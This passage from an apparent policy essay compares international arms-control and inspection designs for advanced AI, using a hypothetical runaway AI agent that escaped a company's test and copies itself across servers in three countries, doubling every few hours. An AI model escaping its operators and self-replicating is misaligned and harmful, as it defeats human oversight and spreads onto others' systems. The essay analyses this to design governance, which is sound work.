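The dialogue's next exchange was due by the end of November, but neither government appears to have publicly reported a session. Competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the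 relationship could bear.

The dialogue has no votes and therefore no formal veto, but each government can still keep an incident from the other by not reporting it. The channel would still be useful. In July 2026, a foreign victim could have learned from a warning within hours that the attacker was a company's runaway test, provided the company knew. But the channel doesn't authorize either government to act against an agent on the other's servers.

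### Who can block and who would join

| Design | Who can block action | Who is exempt | Who acts | Who can stop the action | Why a great power might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No single state, once the treaty had defined the offence | Nobody in the end, but the United States would have disarmed last | The authority inspects, and UN members punish | Presumably a majority of the Security Council | To keep rivals from getting the bomb |
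| Challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, within twelve hours | Nobody under the treaty, though American law lets the president refuse | OPCW inspectors | It ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to more | To check on rivals |
| Buchanan and Keohane | The Council, though a coalition of democracies can overrule it | In practice, states too strong to penalize | The state that asked | Nobody directly; reviewers judge it afterwards | To gain approval for action it might take anyway |
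| Scher and colleagues | The United States or China | In practice both, from challenge inspections | Inspectors and national governments | Either government, for the technical body's decisions | To be sure the other is not racing ahead |
| Miotti | A permanent member, once a case reaches the Security Council | In practice, the permanent members | National governments, and later an agency | Left to later negotiation | To end a race it might lose |
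| US–China dialogue | Either government, by staying silent | It imposes no inspections on anyone | Each government at home | Each government at home | To get early warning at little cost |

The designs that require the most of great powers have had the least success. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up both its own bomb and the veto that protected it from punishment, and it refused. The United States and China announced their dialogue five days after Bessent's proposal because the dialogue requires almost nothing of either. More encouragingly, all five permanent members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can veto an inspection. However, they had less to lose than with atomic weapons, since chemical weapons were of little use to states with nuclear ones.

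Advanced AI is more like atomic energy in 1946, because governments expect it to determine which countries are strongest. Even so, they may accept a reversed vote for inspections well before they accept one for the use of force, because the worst result of an inspection is an embarrassing report.

### The test case under two of these rules

Suppose first that the three host countries belong to an AI treaty with the OPCW's voting rule. The defender requests inspections in all three. The permanent member can lobby the treaty's council but cannot vote on its own case, and 31 members would have to object within twelve hours to block the inspections. If the defender has credible evidence, they would almost certainly go ahead.

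The timetable would be a bigger problem than the vote. If the copies double every six hours, there will be four times as many when the twelve hours end. The chemical inspectors' timetable allows the host about five days between notice and entry to the site. That is enough for twenty doublings, or about a million copies for each original, if the agent could find that many servers. An AI treaty would have to give inspectors remote access to server logs within an hour or so. It also could not let the host log off its computers, since the inspectors would be there to examine them.

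The inspectors could then report where the copies were, but would have no right to delete them. The ally and the unprotected state would probably clear their servers once the evidence was public. The permanent member could ignore the report or shut the inspectors out, and its veto would still protect it from sanctions. But it could no longer claim that the evidence came only from its rival.

Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, large groups of chips would be in monitored facilities before the agent escaped, so inspectors might quickly notice its copies there. They would be less likely to find copies on small clusters and ordinary servers. The main limits might also not cover the agent, because they restrict training and it may only be running copies of a finished model.

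The result would then depend on which permanent member was the host. China or the United States could veto a challenge inspection of its own servers. Britain, France or Russia would have no seat on the original Executive Council, and China and the United States could order it to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even a 24-hour delay would allow a sixteenfold increase in copies. Russia is unlikely to join on those terms, and nobody could safely inspect its servers by force.

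Under both systems, the unprotected state could itself request an inspection of the permanent member's servers. Under the OPCW's rule, the inspection would go ahead if just eleven council members did not object, but under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could refuse the request.
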